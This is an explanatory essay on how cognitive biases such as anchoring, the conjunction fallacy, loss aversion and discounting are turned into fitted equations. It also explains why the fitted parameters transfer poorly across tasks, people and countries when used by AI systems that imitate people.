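People don't have to do this calculation in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have already found good procedures for most decisions, which people then use. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) applies the same idea to a paradox. Psychologists are disappointed by how often people err, while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve. Limited resources could explain both the errors and the versatility, because they force people to use rules that sometimes fail and to become very good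 at using what they have.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Anchoring is one bias that can follow from this trade-off. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes the trade-off in general terms, as one between the harm an error does and the time needed to reduce it. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues worked out the details for numerical estimates in *The anchoring bias reflects resource-rational adjustment* (2018). In their model, a person starts at the anchor and moves by small, partly random steps towards what they believe. Later steps remove much less error than early ones, and at some point the next step is not worth the effort. The person stops there, with an estimate that is still too close to the anchor.

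As a simplified example, suppose there is no randomness and people who thought about the United Nations question for as long as they liked would answer 35%. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between their estimate and 35%, but counts against them as much as an error of 2.2 percentage points.

- From an anchor of 10, the gap is 25 points. The first step removes 5 points and the fourth removes 2.56, but a fifth would remove only 2.05, which is less than it costs. The best policy is to stop after four steps, at 24.8%.
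- From an anchor of 65, the gap is 30 points. The best policy is to stop after five steps, at 44.8%.

These results almost match the medians in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The match is not evidence for the theory, because it depends on the 35%, the fifth and the 2.2 points, which were all chosen freely.

### Can a cost of thinking excuse anything?

The main objection to resource-rational analysis concerns that freedom. A theorist who can choose how much time and effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour optimal, by assuming that the observed procedure takes little and every alternative takes a lot. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in 2012 about Bayesian models of the mind, whose adjustable assumptions let them fit "almost any pattern of results". The five steps add to the worry, since researchers who follow them are meant to revise their assumptions about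 the mind when a prediction fails.

In reply, researchers can vary the penalties and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. In the simplified example, doubling the penalty for errors moves the best stopping points to 29.8% and 40%, which halves the difference between the two groups. Tversky and Kahneman's participants showed no such improvement when paid for accuracy. In 2010, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson suggested that this may be because people who are unsure whether the answer lies above or below an anchor use the extra effort to move the wrong way. They found that payment did help people who were sure of the direction.

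Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the prediction more directly in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018) by separately varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the time penalty was high and more when the error penalty was high, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or the experimenters had given it to them.

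The theory can also fail a test. Lieder and Griffiths discuss experiments in which people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers. Researchers can calculate how much evidence is worth collecting before answering, and by this norm people collect too much and think for too long. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The objection therefore succeeds against an analysis that infers the time and effort of thinking from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but not against one that fixes them beforehand.

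### Correct reasoning with a noisy memory

Costello and Watts explain several biases without any saving of effort. In their model, people judge how likely snow is by going through the days they remember and counting the snowy ones, which is a perfectly good method. But each time they check a memory, there is a small probability *d* that they misread it, so that a snowy day counts as dry or a dry day as snowy. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is:

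(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

Suppose that *d* is 0.1 and that 5 days out of 100 were snowy. On average, a person misses half a snowy day and wrongly counts 9.5 of the other 95 as snowy, which gives an estimate of 14%. Snowy and snowless days are equally likely to be misread, but there are far more snowless days. For the same reason, a true 95% comes out as 86%, while 50% stays at 50%. Random errors in reading memory therefore produce a systematic bias in the estimate, which averaging many people's answers would not remove.

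The formula also explains why people's probability estimates for separate possibilities often add up to more than their estimate for at least one of them happening. With *n* possibilities, the average excess is (*n* − 1)*d*, which is 30 percentage points for four possibilities when *d* = 0.1. For two possibilities that cover every case, such as snow and no snow, the model predicts that the estimates add up to 100% on average, as they do in experiments.

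Costello and Watts tested the model with a combination of estimates in which the distortions should cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the weather experiment, this sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, even though nearly half of the judgements contained a conjunction error. In a second experiment, with 66 people, however, the same sum averaged −3.90, and another that should also have been zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts report a combined average of −0.01, which is close to zero because the positive and negative deviations offset each other.

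Cancellation is weaker evidence for noise than it looks, because a cruder method also produces it. Suppose someone judges "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with extra weight on the lower one, and judges "A or B" with the same extra weight on the higher one. The two answers always add up to P(A) + P(B), even though this person isn't following probability theory. Costello and Watts (2016) acknowledge in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that averaging makes the same prediction. The second experiment provides better evidence for noise, because people with noisier estimates made more conjunction errors (a correlation of 0.57), whereas the averaging account predicts that they should make fewer.

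### Can noise explain Linda?

The original noise model cannot explain why 85% of students judged a combination more probable than one of its parts in the Linda problem. A combination is never more probable than one of its parts, so with equal noise its average estimate can't be higher either. If the two averages are the same, chance makes the estimate for the combination higher half the time, so the model predicts an error rate of at most 50%.

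Costello and Watts first answered that the Linda problem exaggerates the error, and that better-controlled experiments give error rates of 10% to 50%. This helps their case, although the rate was still 56% when Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on Linda.

They later answered that combinations are harder to judge, so estimates of them are noisier. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. If people misread 10% of memories for the single description and 15% for the combination, the average estimates are 14% and 17.8%. The less probable description looks more probable to the average person, so a majority can make the error.

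Experiments with coloured shapes give some independent support for the extra noise. People's estimates for combinations such as "red square" varied more than their estimates for single features, and were further from the truth. Costello and Watts then applied the model to an earlier study of ten scenarios, including Linda. Its predicted error rates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average, though the program could search for a suitable true probability for each combination. It did worst on the most common error, predicting that 65.7% of people would make it when 83.9% did. Measured by negative log-likelihood, that prediction achieves about two-thirds of the improvement over a 50% guess that a perfect prediction would.

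Other experiments count against the idea that people judge by resemblance. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 1991 that conjunction errors were just as common for questions about aliens on imaginary planets, where participants had no idea what a typical alien was like. They were also as common when the combination concerned two people, such as Linda being a feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz.

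But Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue that noise does not explain the conjunction fallacy. In a 2013 study, Tentori, Crupi and Russo described a violin graduate and asked people whether various statements about her were probable. People committed the fallacy more often with "an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" than with "an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella". Far more people own umbrellas than teach music, so the umbrella version is closer in probability to "an expert mountaineer" alone, and noise should have produced more errors there. The fallacy seems to depend on how strongly the description supports the added detail. Crupi and Tentori also point out that even if noise did cause the fallacy, people's judgements would still be systematically biased.

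### The norm decides the size of the bias

Take a participant who starts from 10 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment and answers 25%. Using the invented figures from the anchoring example, the size of the bias depends entirely on the norm:

| Norm | Right answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is free | 35% | 10 points too low |
| Each step costs 1.1 points of error | 29.8% | 4.8 points too low |
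| Each step costs 2.2 points of error | 24.8% | Almost none |

An imitator that only has to predict this answer can ignore the table, since the participant says 25% in every row. The choice of model matters when conditions change. If the stakes go up, a resource-rational model predicts a smaller anchoring effect, while a model with a fixed bias of 10 points predicts no change. The noise model also predicts no change in probability estimates, unless higher stakes make people read their memories more carefully.

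*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), an article about robotics and control, identifies an advantage here for engineers. Once they have specified the task and the time and effort that thinking takes, they can calculate the best procedure within those limits for a situation where nobody has collected data. This only works if they have estimated the time and effort correctly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that recent proposals in AI safety have taken up resource rationality because AI systems have to serve people with limited cognitive abilities. An assistant built on the first row of the table would try to correct the participant's answer by 10 points, while one built on the last row would leave it alone, on the grounds that the question wasn't worth more thought.

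## How is a bias turned into an equation?

An AI that imitates people needs a probability for every possible response, and a description such as "people dislike losses" doesn't provide those probabilities. A researcher can write an equation that does, or let a model learn them from a large data set. Equations came first and are most developed for choices between gambles. Most have one part that assigns a value to each option and another that converts the values into the probability of choosing each option.

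### Expected utility

Suppose you can have $50 for certain or a 5% chance of $1,000. The gamble is also worth $50 on average, so its expected value gives no reason to prefer either option. Expected utility replaces each amount *x* with its utility *u*(*x*), a number for how much that amount matters to the person, and weights it by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

A second $500 usually matters less than the first, so economists draw utility as a curve that flattens as the amounts grow. If *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.88, then $50 has a utility of 31.3 and $1,000 has a utility of 436.5, which is about 14 times as much instead of 20 times. A 5% chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.05 × 436.5 = 21.8, which is less than 31.3, so the person should take the $50.

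Any flattening curve leads to the same choice, because the two options have the same average. But a flattening curve can't explain why people buy lottery tickets, which on average pay back less than they cost. A steepening curve could explain the tickets, but not why many of the same people also pay an insurer more than their expected loss.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, changed expected utility in two ways. In their theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, not as a level of wealth. They also give each outcome a decision weight, which differs from its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, published a revised version with formulas for both. For an amount of money *x*, the value of winning it and the value of losing it are:

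$$v(\text{win } x) = x^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad v(\text{lose } x) = -\lambda\, x^{\alpha}$$

The weight of a probability *p* is:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The three parameters have the following meanings:

- α is the curvature. At 1, a gain of $200 is worth exactly twice a gain of $100. Lower values make each extra dollar count for less. The median estimate was 0.88.
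- λ is loss aversion. The median of 2.25 means that losing an amount counts 2.25 times as much as winning it.
- γ controls the weighting. At 1, people use the true probabilities. Lower values give small probabilities too much weight, and moderate and large ones too little. The median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

These estimates came from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions.

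In the $50 example, the formula turns the 5% probability into a weight of about 0.13. The gamble is then worth 57.5 (0.13 × 436.5, using the unrounded weight), against 31.3 for the sure sum. The extra weight on the small probability outweighs the effect of the curvature, so the model predicts that the person will gamble. It values the gamble as highly as a certain $100.

To show how well the formulas work, the table lists the sure amount that the median student considered as good as a chance of winning $100, next to the amount that the formulas give with α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61.

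| Chance of winning $100 | Expected value | Formulas | Median student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $37 | $36 |
| 75% | $75 | $53 | $52 |
| 95% | $95 | $77 | $78 |

Two parameters reproduce most of the pattern, though they were estimated partly from these same answers. The formulas fit worst at 5%, where they account for only about half of the students' overvaluation. They also fit poorly when a gamble mixes gains and losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 if the other outcome was a gain of $202, but the formulas with the median parameters predict that the gain would have to be about $274.

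People seem to overvalue small chances even when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students valued a 5% chance at three times its expected value, which is hard to explain as a way of saving mental effort.

For a gamble with several prizes, the revised theory applies *w* to the chance of winning at least a given amount, then subtracts *w* of the chance of winning more. If a die pays $2, $4 or $6 when it lands on that number, the weight for $6 is *w*(1/6), or 0.24. The weight for $4 is *w*(1/3) − *w*(1/6), which is only 0.10, although both prizes have a one-in-six chance. The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that people would choose a plainly worse gamble unless they had first ruled it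 out.

### From values to probabilities

Prospect theory as described so far predicts that everyone with the median parameters always takes the gamble, but real people are less consistent. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory’s Functional Menagerie*, reviewed eight studies that repeated the same choices and found that people usually changed their answer 10% to 30% of the time.

The changes follow a pattern. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one participant was repeatedly offered a bet with a one-in-three chance of winning a prize and a loss of five cents otherwise. He always refused when the prize was seven cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, he accepted more often as the prize grew. A model with a fixed error rate, in which people choose by mistake equally often on every question, can't produce this pattern.

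The usual solution is the softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta V(A)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V(j)}}$$

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call β the inverse temperature, and others call it sensitivity. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β rises, they choose the best option more reliably. With two options, the probability of choosing each one depends only on the difference in their values, so the person picks the worse option less often when it is much worse. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the same rule appears in machine learning as Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers what people want from what they do.

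The table shows the predicted share of people who choose the 5% chance of $1,000. The middle column uses the true probability and the right-hand column uses prospect theory's weight.

| Sensitivity β | With the true 5% | With a weight of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 99% |

The noise parameter, β, matters as much as the bias, γ. Adding the bias moves the prediction by 9 percentage points when β is 0.01 and by 41 when β is 0.05. Someone who knows γ exactly but has no idea of β can predict only that the share will be above half.

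Softmax also assumes that people choose more consistently when the stakes are higher. If every amount is multiplied by ten, the choice is between $500 and a 5% chance of $10,000. The difference in value grows more than sevenfold, and at a sensitivity of 0.05 the predicted share of gamblers rises from 79% to almost 100%. An alternative rule by the psychologist Duncan Luce uses the ratio of the values instead of their difference. In its simplest form, with the same value function, it predicts 65% at both stakes. Both rules are consistent with a biased but noisy chooser, so researchers have to compare them on data to determine which is right.

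### Fitting the numbers

Researchers usually choose parameter values by maximum likelihood. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each choice a person made, and look for the parameter values that make the total as high as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood.

Suppose 60 of 100 people take the gamble. With the prospect-theory weight and a sensitivity of 0.05, the model correctly predicts the majority choice, but its log loss is 0.76 nats per choice, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.0155 makes the model predict a 60% share and gives the lowest possible loss, 0.67.

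But the 60% also fits people with a weaker bias and less noise. Raising γ to 0.78 lowers the weight of a 5% chance to 0.09, and with a sensitivity of 0.05 the model again predicts 60%. One question can't separate the bias from the noise, so researchers ask many, with different prizes and probabilities.

Nobody can find the best values for several parameters by hand. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* describes a common procedure for fitting prospect theory to one person's choices. A program tries combinations of parameter values on a coarse grid, takes the 30 best, and improves each one in small steps. Starting from many combinations reduces the risk of stopping at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

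Stott gave 96 people 90 questions each and fitted 256 versions of prospect theory to each person's answers separately. Each version combined one of eight value functions, one of eight weighting functions and one of four choice rules. Random guessing would give a log-likelihood of 90 × ln 0.5 = −62.4. The median fit reached −37.2, which means the model typically assigned a probability of about 0.66 to the choice the person made. Stott suggests 0.75 as a realistic target, since people change about a quarter of their answers when asked again.

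### Comparing models

A model with more parameters nearly always fits better, even if it has only learned the noise. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for each choice, which records what the person chose. It fits perfectly and predicts nothing. The cleanest protection is to test a model on choices that it was not fitted to. When data are scarce, researchers instead subtract a penalty for each parameter. Two common scores, both better when lower, are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

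$$AIC = -2\ln L + 2k \qquad\qquad BIC = -2\ln L + k\ln T$$

Here ln *L* is the maximum log-likelihood, *k* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of choices. With 90 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC, and by more than 2.25 to improve the BIC. One of Stott's versions of prospect theory has three parameters, and a more flexible version, with a separate value for each amount of money, has 11. The flexible version's log-likelihood would have to be more than 8 higher to give it the better AIC, and more than 18 higher to give it the better BIC.

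Stott compared the versions using AIC, and the flexible ones generally did worse. The best combination had a power curve for value, a softmax choice rule and Drazen Prelec's one-parameter weighting function, *w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^γ). Six other combinations did almost as well. Luce's ratio rule was marginally the best of the four choice rules on average, but the best combination didn't use it. How each part ranked depended on the others, so it makes little sense to ask which weighting function is correct without specifying how people turn values into choices.

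Researchers also need to check that their method could have found the right answer. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating choices from a model with known parameters and then trying to recover those parameters from the choices. In one of their simulations, the artificial participants slightly preferred the left option. When the fitted model had no term for this preference, its estimates of the other parameters were much less accurate, because the systematic preference was counted as noise.

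A model can win such a comparison and still be poor, since all the candidates may be missing the same thing. To look for signs of this, Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measured how far a few simple rules, such as choosing the gamble with the better most-likely payoff, could account for each person's choices. He then did the same for choices simulated from prospect theory fitted to that person. The real choices followed a few rules more closely than the simulated ones did for 61.5% of the 686 people in one data set, by a conventional statistical test. The figure fell to 23% when the test also allowed for chance in which problems people had seen, and it was 14% in a different data set. Prospect theory therefore seems to miss something about how some people choose, though it's unclear how many.

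### Choices over time

Impatience can also be written as an equation. The norm is exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. If you prefer $100 today to $120 in 30 days, you should also prefer $100 in 100 days to $120 in 130 days, because the extra wait is 30 days in both cases. Many people instead prefer the $120 when both rewards are far away, then switch to the $100 as it gets close.

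Hyperbolic discounting reproduces the switch by dividing an amount *A* by a number that grows steadily with the delay *D*:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

If *k* = 0.01 per day, the $120 in 30 days is worth 120 / 1.3 = $92.31, so the person takes $100 today. If both rewards are delayed by another 100 days, the smaller is worth 100 / 2 = $50 and the larger 120 / 2.3 = $52.17. The person now prefers to wait for the larger reward, but will change their mind when the smaller one is less than 50 days away.

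Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson popularised in 1997. It keeps exponential discounting but applies one extra reduction, β, to everything that is not immediate (this β has nothing to do with the softmax parameter):

$$V = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } D = 0 \\ \beta\,\delta^{D} A & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999 per day, the $120 in 30 days is worth $93.16, so this person also takes the $100 today. If both rewards are delayed by another 100 days, they are worth $72.38 and $84.29, and the person prefers to wait for the $120.

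The two equations agree on both choices but disagree about others, such as a choice between $100 in 10 days and $120 in 40 days. The hyperbolic chooser takes the $100, which has a present value of $90.91, compared with $85.71 for the $120. The quasi-hyperbolic chooser waits for the $120, because neither reward is immediate and the extra reduction applies to both. An imitator fitted only to choices that involve money today could use either equation without the difference showing.

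### Biases without an agreed equation

Prospect theory and the two discounting formulas are the closest the field has to accepted equations. For errors in judging probabilities, researchers have equations that describe a person's answer after it is given, but they can't predict how large the error will be.

Neglect of base rates is an example. In 1980 the economist David Grether used a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable exponents:

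posterior odds = (prior odds)^*a* × (strength of evidence)^*b*

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. In the question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and a positive test multiplies them by 20, which gives a probability of 2%. If *a*, the exponent on the prior odds, is zero, the base rate has no effect. The odds are then 20 to 1 and the probability is 95%, the most common wrong answer. The exponent on the evidence, *b*, varies between problems. People who judged coloured balls from an urn gave the evidence too little weight, so their *b* is below 1, while practitioners who interpreted tests for urine infections gave it about the right weight. Researchers therefore have to measure the exponents again for each kind of problem.

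Anchoring has a similar equation, in which an estimate is a weighted average of the anchor and the answer the person would have given without it. The wheel-of-fortune results fit a weight of 0.36 on the anchor and an unanchored answer of about 34%. The fit is exact only because the equation has two unknowns and there are two medians to match. The equation also implies that an absurd anchor of 10,000% would produce an estimate above 3,600%. The model in which people adjust until another step isn't worth the effort avoids this problem, but using it requires an estimate of how much effort each step takes.

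The conjunction fallacy can be modelled as a result of noise, of averaging, or of how strongly the description supports the added detail. These models make different predictions about which combinations will mislead people, and none has become standard.

Framing is harder still, because prospect theory covers only part of it. If the formulas apply to lives as they do to dollars, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and the gamble is worth 94. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 people is worth −439 and the gamble −353. The formulas therefore predict the reversal of preference found in the 1981 experiment, but not its size. If sensitivity to these differences in value is set so that 72% of people choose the certain option in the first version, 99.9% should choose the gamble in the second. In the experiment, 78% did.

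The calculation also assumes that readers measure gains and losses from the starting point the wording suggests. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available", and an imitator given a new problem still has to guess whether its reader will see a gain or a loss.

Attribute substitution is mostly a verbal account. It doesn't predict which easier question people will answer, or how often. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, has had formal models since at least 1999, when Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled people who sometimes misread contrary evidence as support. No single formula covers everything psychologists mean by the term, which includes searching selectively for evidence as well as misreading it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the heuristics people use in choosing are hard to analyse formally because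 their use depends on how a problem is worded, how the experimenter asks for an answer, and the context.

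## Why do the fitted numbers fail to transfer?

Even the biases that have equations depend on wording and context. Tversky and Kahneman estimated prospect theory's best-known parameters from 25 graduate students, who read the exact odds of each gamble before choosing. Those numbers often don't hold for other people, other kinds of decision or odds that nobody has stated, so an imitator that uses them may wrongly predict whether a shopper in another country will risk buying a second-hand phone.

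### Reading the odds and learning them

*The description–experience gap*, an article for decision neuroscientists, points out that few choices in real life come with complete and explicit odds. People usually have to learn the odds from past outcomes. To study this, researchers show participants two boxes on a screen. Participants open each box as often as they like, see an amount of money each time, and then make one choice that counts.

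In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig report results from a 2004 experiment that presented the same gambles in both ways. The table gives the share of people who chose the gamble over the sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure amount | Odds described | Odds learned from draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $32 | Win $3 | 48% | 20% |
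| 80% chance of winning $4 | Win $3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing $32 | Lose $3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing $4 | Lose $3 | 72% | 44% |

In every row, people who learned the odds from draws behaved as if the less likely outcome mattered less than it did to people who read the odds. An imitator that had learned the 36% in the second row from descriptions would score 0.95 nats when predicting people who learned from draws. A coin flip would score 0.69, and the best possible score is 0.37.

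The gap is usually smaller than this. Wulff and colleagues collected 80 data sets from experiments with draws and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points by one measure and 13.4 by another. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but much smaller when both were risky. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

The main cause was that people drew too few samples. In choices between a sure amount and a gamble, people made a median of 14 draws, or about seven from each box. The chance of never seeing a 10% prize in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. If nobody who missed the $32 prize chose the gamble, and people who saw it chose the gamble as often as those who read about it, 25% would choose the gamble, close to the 20% in the table.

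The same calculation is less accurate for the 80% chance of winning $4. Some people would never see the gamble pay nothing and would always choose it, but including them raises the predicted share who choose the gamble only to 49%, far below the observed 88%. Part of the remaining difference may come from people who saw a zero less often than its true rate of 20%. But Wulff and colleagues found that a gap persisted even when sampling error was almost absent.

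One possible explanation is that people give unlikely outcomes too little weight when they learn about them from experience, which would reverse prospect theory's weighting function. Of the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, however, 12 found too little weight on rare events and 14 found too much. *Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* describes an experiment that failed to reproduce the classic description-experience gap, although participants had correctly learned which outcomes were more probable. An imitator therefore can't simply switch to a second set of parameters whenever people learn from experience.

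The difference extends beyond gambling. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig discuss why babies seem to be good intuitive statisticians while adults often reason badly about probabilities. Babies learn from what they see, whereas adults in the classic experiments had to work from written summaries. Error rates on a written question about disease may therefore be a poor guide to how a doctor judges patients after years of seeing similar cases.

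### One person, many tasks

An AI imitating a particular person might try to measure that person's parameters instead of using a stranger's, but it would then need scores that carry over from one task to another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested whether such scores carry over. They had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin each spend a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. Some measures came from tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. Others came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk or how often people smoked, drank or gambled.

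The average correlation between scores on the tasks was only 0.08, so someone in the more daring half of the group on one task has about a 53% chance of being in the more daring half on another. Scores on attitude questionnaires correlated better with each other, at 0.20 on average, but their average correlation with the task scores was 0.06. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, similarly question whether any single task can measure a person's appetite for risk.

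One reason for the poor agreement is that people's scores on the same task change when they repeat it. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Their estimates of reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error, averaged 0.25 for tasks and 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks.

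Random error limits how strongly two measures can correlate. Even if they measure exactly the same thing, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two typical tasks, that limit is 0.25. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20, so noise could account for much of the weak agreement between tasks in their data. For a task and an attitude question, the limit is about 0.39, but the average correlation was around 0.1 or less, so these measures seem to capture different things.

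In *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) also found low reliability in tasks that measure self-control. Other researchers called their conclusion hasty, arguing that tasks can be reliable and predict some behaviour that questionnaires miss.

An effect can replicate well even when the task measures individuals unreliably, which Craig Hedge and colleagues called the reliability paradox in 2018. Experimenters prefer tasks in which nearly everyone shows an effect of similar size, because such effects are easy to reproduce. But if people hardly differ, most of the measured differences between them will be noise. Anchoring, for example, could replicate in every laboratory, and the results could still provide almost no information about which of two people is more prone to it.

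### Is anyone generally biased?

In 2015, Predrag Teovanović and colleagues found little evidence that each person has one general level of bias, which would let a few questions predict all of that person's errors. They gave 243 undergraduates tests of seven biases, including anchoring, neglect of base rates and the sunk cost fallacy. Six tests were reasonably reliable, but the correlations between the tests were low, and most of what each test measured was specific to it. This is stronger evidence than the weak agreement between risk tasks, because the tests' reliability makes random error a less plausible explanation.

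There is also some evidence of a more general skill. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave 360 adults decision tasks, some of which tested resistance to framing and sunk costs. Those with better overall scores reported fewer bad outcomes in their own lives. A weak general tendency could help predict how someone's life goes on average, but it does little to predict whether they will misjudge Linda or the price of a jacket.

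### People in other countries

Most of the data behind the equations come from a small part of humanity. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reported in 2010 that 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Samples from elsewhere can also be narrow. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* notes that in a 45-country survey of discounting, the non-Western participants were students of economics or business.

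Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller hypothetical sums of money now and larger ones later. The first question offered about 10% of a typical month's household income immediately or 10% more than that in a year, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. The researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient).

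Average scores by country ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. An imitator fitted only to Japanese participants would greatly overestimate how patient Argentinians are. But differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variation in scores, so adding a person's country to the model would still leave out most of the information needed to predict their answers.

Some of the variation between countries may reflect inflation rather than patience. Ruggeri and colleagues found that discounting was much stronger where inflation was very high. If prices rise by 50% in a year, 550 pesos paid next year will buy only what 367 pesos buy now. Taking 500 pesos today is therefore sensible, but it will look like impatience in a discounting equation that ignores inflation. The fitted number would then be wrong for the same person once prices stabilised.

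### How much worse is a loss?

Even the average size of a well-known bias is uncertain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, which means a loss counted about twice as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's study had put λ at 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the 1.955 figure with two earlier meta-analyses. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a λ of 1.31 in 17 studies of lotteries. Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, in 33 studies of how consumers choose brands.

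A gamble with an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100 shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The table uses a softmax sensitivity of 0.05, with no curvature and no distortion of probabilities.

| Estimate of λ | Smallest prize worth risking $100 for | Predicted share who take the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (lotteries) | $131 | 62% |
| 1.49 (brand choice) | $149 | 51% |
| 1.73 (brand choice, other model) | $173 | 36% |
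| 1.955 (Brown and colleagues) | $196 | 24% |
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | $225 | 13% |

In every row, losses count for more than gains, but the predictions range from a clear majority to about one person in eight. Brown and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.10 for the mean, but estimates from individual studies can lie well outside it. They also found few study features that correlated substantially with the size of the estimates, so a designer has little guidance on which value to use in a new setting.

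### Different numbers, same choices

Some disagreement between estimates may come from the equations themselves, because very different parameter values can predict almost the same choices, even over several questions. For example, Ann and Ben might each consider a gamble with even chances of winning a prize or losing $100. Ann weighs losses twice as much as gains and values each extra dollar the same (λ = 2, α = 1). Ben weighs losses only about one and a half times as much as gains, but values each extra dollar less than the one before (λ = 1.52, α = 0.6). Ann's sensitivity is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.28.

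| Prize | Chance that Ann accepts | Chance that Ben accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 27% | 24% |
| $150 | 38% | 37% |
| $200 | 50% | 50% |
| $250 | 62% | 62% |
| $300 | 73% | 71% |

If Ann answered each question 18 times, the expected log-likelihood of her 90 choices would be only about 0.06 higher with her own parameters than with Ben's, which is too small a difference for any researcher to tell them apart. But if they were offered $50 for certain or an even chance of $120, Ann would choose the gamble with probability 55% and Ben with probability 39%. An imitator with the wrong parameters could therefore predict the original choices almost perfectly and still mispredict the answers to different questions.

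A parameter-recovery test can reveal the problem before anyone collects data. The researcher simulates Ann's answers, fits the model to them and checks whether the fit recovers her parameters. With only the five questions in the table, the fit would often return values closer to Ben's. Adding choices between gains would help, because loss aversion doesn't affect them and so they give separate information about curvature.

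Håkan Nilsson, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers used such a test on prospect theory in 2011. They showed that the theory can produce loss aversion without its loss-aversion parameter, λ, if gains and losses have different curvatures. If λ is 1, the exponent for gains is 0.80 and the exponent for losses is 0.95, a loss of $100 counts 100^0.15, or about two, times as much as a gain of $100. At $10,000, the loss counts about four times as much as the gain. Someone who looked only at λ would wrongly conclude that a person with these parameters wasn't loss-averse.

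### Different theories, same choices

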